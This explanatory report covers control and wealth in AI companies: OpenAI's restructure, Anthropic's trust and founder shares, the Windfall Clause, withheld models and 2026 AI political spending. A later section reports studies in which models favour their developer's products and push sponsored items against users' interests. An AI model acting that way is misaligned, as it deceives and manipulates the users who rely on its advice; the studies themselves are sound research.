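A simplified example shows what the nonprofit gained and lost. Suppose the old caps had limited investors and employees to $600 billion in total, and the nonprofit received only what was left after that:

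| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $400 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.4 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit is better off with shares if OpenAI ends up worth less than about $810 billion, and worse off if it ends up worth more. It gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI became extremely valuable, which is the outcome the caps were designed for.

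The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which would require average growth of almost 17% a year. OpenAI calls the additional equity "significant" without giving an amount, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the loss it would make up. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

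The foundation is already the largest American charity by assets. At the end of 2025, its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of its assets. This figure is a poor guide to its future giving, because the foundation had about $14 million at the start of the year and received its new shares in late October.

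### Who can overrule OpenAI's managers

The foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. In principle, it could dismiss a board that let OpenAI's AI serve a few investors. But when OpenAI described the new structure, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI planned for one of those seven to leave the company's board within a year. With so much overlap, the foundation is unlikely to stop what the company's directors have approved.

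The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days of his dismissal, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. A board has much less power to dismiss a chief executive if the employees and the main investor would go with him.

OpenAI has changed its statements of purpose more often than its structure. Fortune (2026) reports that the company changed its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings, and removed the last references to safety in the most recent one. OpenAI replied that the new wording serves the same goal. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Posts Five-Principle Framework for AGI, Altman Concedes Bigger Role* quotes a promise Altman made in April 2026 to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". Like the charter, this promise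 states an intention but gives nobody a vote.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its seven founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders jointly own one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. People who buy ordinary shares split the other 49.9%, however many shares they own.

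Suppose Anthropic's managers wanted to keep its best model for trading, against the trustees' wishes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or appoint new ones, to overrule or dismiss the managers. This could work, but the trustees would first have to find out about the plan.

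The trust is also less independent than its four seats suggest. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, points out that one of those seats was empty in early October, which left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees, who have a special class of voting shares, agree with them. He expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay.

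The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders. The trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, have their own reputations to protect. But no trustee has publicly opposed Anthropic's management on a major decision, so nobody knows how the trust would behave in a serious dispute.

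### Giving away the money and keeping the vote

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, far more than the 10% that Alexander mentioned for Dario Amodei. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each owns about 240 million shares. If they all keep their promise, together they will give away about $112 billion at the listing price, and each will have about $4 billion left.

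The pledges would greatly limit the founders' personal fortunes but not their control. Together they own about 9% of the company. After giving away 80% of that, they would own about 2%, but their special share would still carry 50.1% of the votes. That share lapses only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If a majority of the founders can't agree how to vote, their votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

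Founders' control could protect the public as well as threaten it. A founder who can't be outvoted can refuse to sell a dangerous but profitable product that ordinary shareholders might insist on selling. Public benefit corporations such as Anthropic and OpenAI must also weigh their stated purpose against profit. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, not customers or workers harmed by the company's AI. In a listed company, those suing must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

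Google and SpaceX have simpler arrangements, with no outside trust that elects most of the board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, through shares with ten votes each. SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok, gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it listed in June 2026. Founder control is common elsewhere too. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

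### The Windfall Clause

A company could also promise to share its profits without giving up control. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating a large part of any profits so extreme that they could come only from an economic transformation. A fuller version, which the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published in 2020, gives an example in which the payment depends on profit as a share of world output:

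payment = 1% of profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output + 20% of profit between 1% and 10% + 50% of profit above 10%

If world output is $120 trillion, the payments start at a yearly profit of $120 billion:

| Yearly profit | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $261 billion (Nvidia's current rate) | $1.4 billion | 0.5% |
| $3 trillion | $371 billion | 12% |
| $20 trillion | $6.2 trillion | 31% |

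The promise has a low expected cost because the threshold is so high. Investors who think a $3 trillion profit has a one in a thousand chance will hardly care about losing 12% of it. Even so, no leading AI company has publicly adopted the clause. OpenAI's former caps came closest. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares, worth around $70 billion at the listing price, into a fund for the public benefit. That fund also gains from ordinary success, but its share doesn't rise if profits become extreme.

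*Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way for cases in which taxes would be insufficient. The clause's main weakness is enforcement. A company with $3 trillion in profit would have more money than most governments and could afford a long lawsuit against the charities it owed. It could also move profit to an affiliate that never signed, or spend the money on more computers and report a small profit. Even if a company honors the clause, its owners can become extremely rich before there is any profit to share. Anthropic's founders, for example, became billionaires while the company was losing money.

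Companies may also change the terms once the promised payout looks likely. For an investor who bought into OpenAI at a valuation of $3 billion, a 100-fold cap would have begun to limit returns at a valuation of around $300 billion, ignoring dilution. OpenAI abolished the caps when it was worth about $500 billion. It needed its board's agreement and negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but it didn't need the agreement of the public, which the caps were supposed to benefit. A clause that gave many independent parties a right to sue would be harder to renegotiate, but companies would be less willing to sign it.

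### Who gets to use the strongest models

A company's owners have the greatest advantage when nobody else can use its best model. Labs have long withheld models, usually citing safety. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's, because it might help people write fake news. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything with that much mathematical ability for several months.

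In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, including large technology companies and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding security flaws that defenders needed time to repair their software before attackers had similar tools. This is a good reason to restrict the release, but the restriction also let Anthropic choose which companies to protect first.

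Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared in November that their companies' most advanced internal models were too powerful to release safely, according to an Axios report summarized in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. points out that a model nobody can buy earns no revenue. Giving up that revenue makes it more believable that a company is withholding a model for safety, unless it earns at least as much by using the model itself.

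Internal use of AI probably matters most in building the next model. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in Anthropic's filing is to use AI to improve AI, and Anthropic warns in the filing that it will lose to its competitors if it fails to do this. Suppose an unreleased model makes a lab's researchers 50% more productive. They do nine months' work in six months, so the lab gains three months on a competitor without such a model. If the competitor has an equally good internal model, neither gains on the other, but both pull further ahead of everyone else.

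Some outsiders have a contractual right to the best models. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any artificial general intelligence, once an independent panel has verified it. This access could be more valuable to Microsoft than the power to vote out OpenAI's directors, which it doesn't have.

Regulators can see part of what happens inside the labs. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A lab that used an unreleased model to invest would have no reason to mention it in these summaries, because trading profits are not a catastrophic risk.

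### Whom the models are trained to serve

A model could refuse to help its owner. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, tells Claude not to help any person or group concentrate power in extreme and illegitimate ways, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution compares Claude to the "many hands" that people seizing power have always needed, such as soldiers and officials who could refuse orders. This addresses 80,000 Hours' worry that an owner with a large AI workforce would not have to persuade anybody.

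Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by asking how someone is gaining it, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold that person to account, and whether they are acting openly. Fraud and coercion count against legitimacy, while making a better product or forming a voluntary alliance is usually fine. This would permit most of the ways of increasing returns that economists worry about. A fund that used Claude to pick shares, or an employer that used it to bargain, would not break any rule by getting richer, even if thousands of such uses slowly concentrated wealth.

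The constitution also has a gap that matters more for owners than for users. It applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic says some of its specialized models don't fully fit it. More fundamentally, if Claude refused to help with a plan inside Anthropic, the refusal might delay the plan and alert some employees, but the company's leaders control the training and could still train a model that agreed.

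Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give the company's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people, apart from avoiding harm to the company through its own conduct. In *DarkBench* (2025), Kran and colleagues used 660 prompts to test models from several companies for manipulative behaviour, including a preference for the developer's own products. They concluded that some models had this preference. A user who asks a chatbot which chatbot is best may not notice this bias, because the answer can sound reasonable whichever one it recommends.

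Advertising creates a stronger conflict of interest. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues tested how models behave when their operator earns money from certain products. Most of the models put the company ahead of the user in at least some situations. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. The test did not measure how often real operators ask models to put the company first. When OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said they would not influence the answers.

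### Who paid for the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors spent heavily on American politics in 2025 and 2026, though not all with the same goals. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, began in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, though news reports often call the network OpenAI-backed. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says such spending aims to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

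Two former members of Congress from different parties set up Public First, which supported candidates who wanted more regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's political arm in February 2026. Meta, the owner of Facebook, put about $65 million into its own groups, mostly for elections to state office.

The two main networks spent $50.7 million on party primaries, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of this, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written an AI safety bill in New York's legislature. He lost in June, but thought the spending had at least drawn attention to AI. His defeat is poor evidence of what the money achieved, because money was also spent supporting him and voters had many other reasons to choose between the candidates.

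Donors became more cautious after that. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash across its network. It had also sent over $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. When a committee pays a company that then pays somebody else, public records may show only the first payment. A watchdog group alleges that routing the money this way broke disclosure rules.

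Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by pro-industry AI super PACs lost in November, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest general-election bet. Public First, which was on the opposing side and had an interest in saying so, called the outcome a "crushing blow" to efforts against regulation. A network's win record can overstate or understate its influence. It can claim victories it did nothing to bring about if it backs candidates in safe seats, and it may lose most races but still gain votes for its candidates if it backs underdogs.

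### Lobbying and what followed

Lobbying is steadier than election spending and gets less attention. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta disclosed more than $26 million. These figures leave out much of what the companies spend on research institutes, advertising and lobbying state governments.

The industry has had mixed results on policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, although much of the industry wanted the ban. In December President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge such rules in court. That month New York's governor signed Bores's bill after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's weaker law. The industry gained something from both December decisions, but they should not be attributed to the super PACs,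 because they came before most of the election spending and Trump had already supported a single national standard for months.

Donors who support regulation can also be self-interested. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to win rules that would burden smaller competitors. Anthropic denied this and pointed out that it had supported exemptions for small companies. A rule can make the public safer and still help the large company that asked for it, so a donor's motives don't determine whether the rule is good.

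### Whether money changes policy

Researchers have found that campaign donations have a smaller direct effect on legislators' votes than most people expect. In 2003, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of American legislators' votes. In roughly three quarters of cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or appeared to work against the donor. Donors mostly give to politicians who already agree with them, which makes it hard to tell whether a donation changed anyone's mind.

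The evidence that donations buy access is much better. Kalla and Broockman (2016) had a political group request meetings with 191 congressional offices to discuss a bill. The group told randomly chosen offices that the people attending were donors, and told the others only that they were local constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when told they would be meeting donors. Because the offices were chosen at random, the difference almost certainly came from the word "donor", though it doesn't show that the meetings changed any votes.

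Even a tiny effect can make lobbying worthwhile for a company with a lot at stake. Spending is profitable if

change in the chance of a rule × cost of the rule to the company > amount spent

A rule that reduced the value of a $1 trillion company by 1% would cost it $10 billion. Spending $20 million against the rule would be profitable if it lowered the chance of the rule passing by more than 0.2 percentage points. No study of votes in Congress could detect an effect that small. Similarly, Kang (2016) found that lobbying in the energy industry had a very small effect on whether a policy passed, but still earned companies an estimated average return of over 130%.

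Owners' political spending pays off more easily as their companies grow. If the company becomes worth $10 trillion and the rule would still cost it 1%, the same $20 million pays for itself with a change of only 0.02 percentage points. A political advantage that grows with wealth is one way the entrenchment L Rudolf L describes could begin long before AI replaces workers.

Opposition between donors limits the effect of this spending. When Leading the Future and Public First back opposing candidates, some of their money cancels out, and voters hear both arguments. But the two networks mostly disagree about safety rules and whether states may write them. On questions where AI companies' interests coincide, such as how heavily to tax their profits, there may be no rich donor on the other side. Amodei has been a partial exception. In 2025 he suggested that AI companies might pay about 3% of their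 revenue to the government for redistribution. For Anthropic, that would be roughly $2 billion a year at its latest revenue rate.
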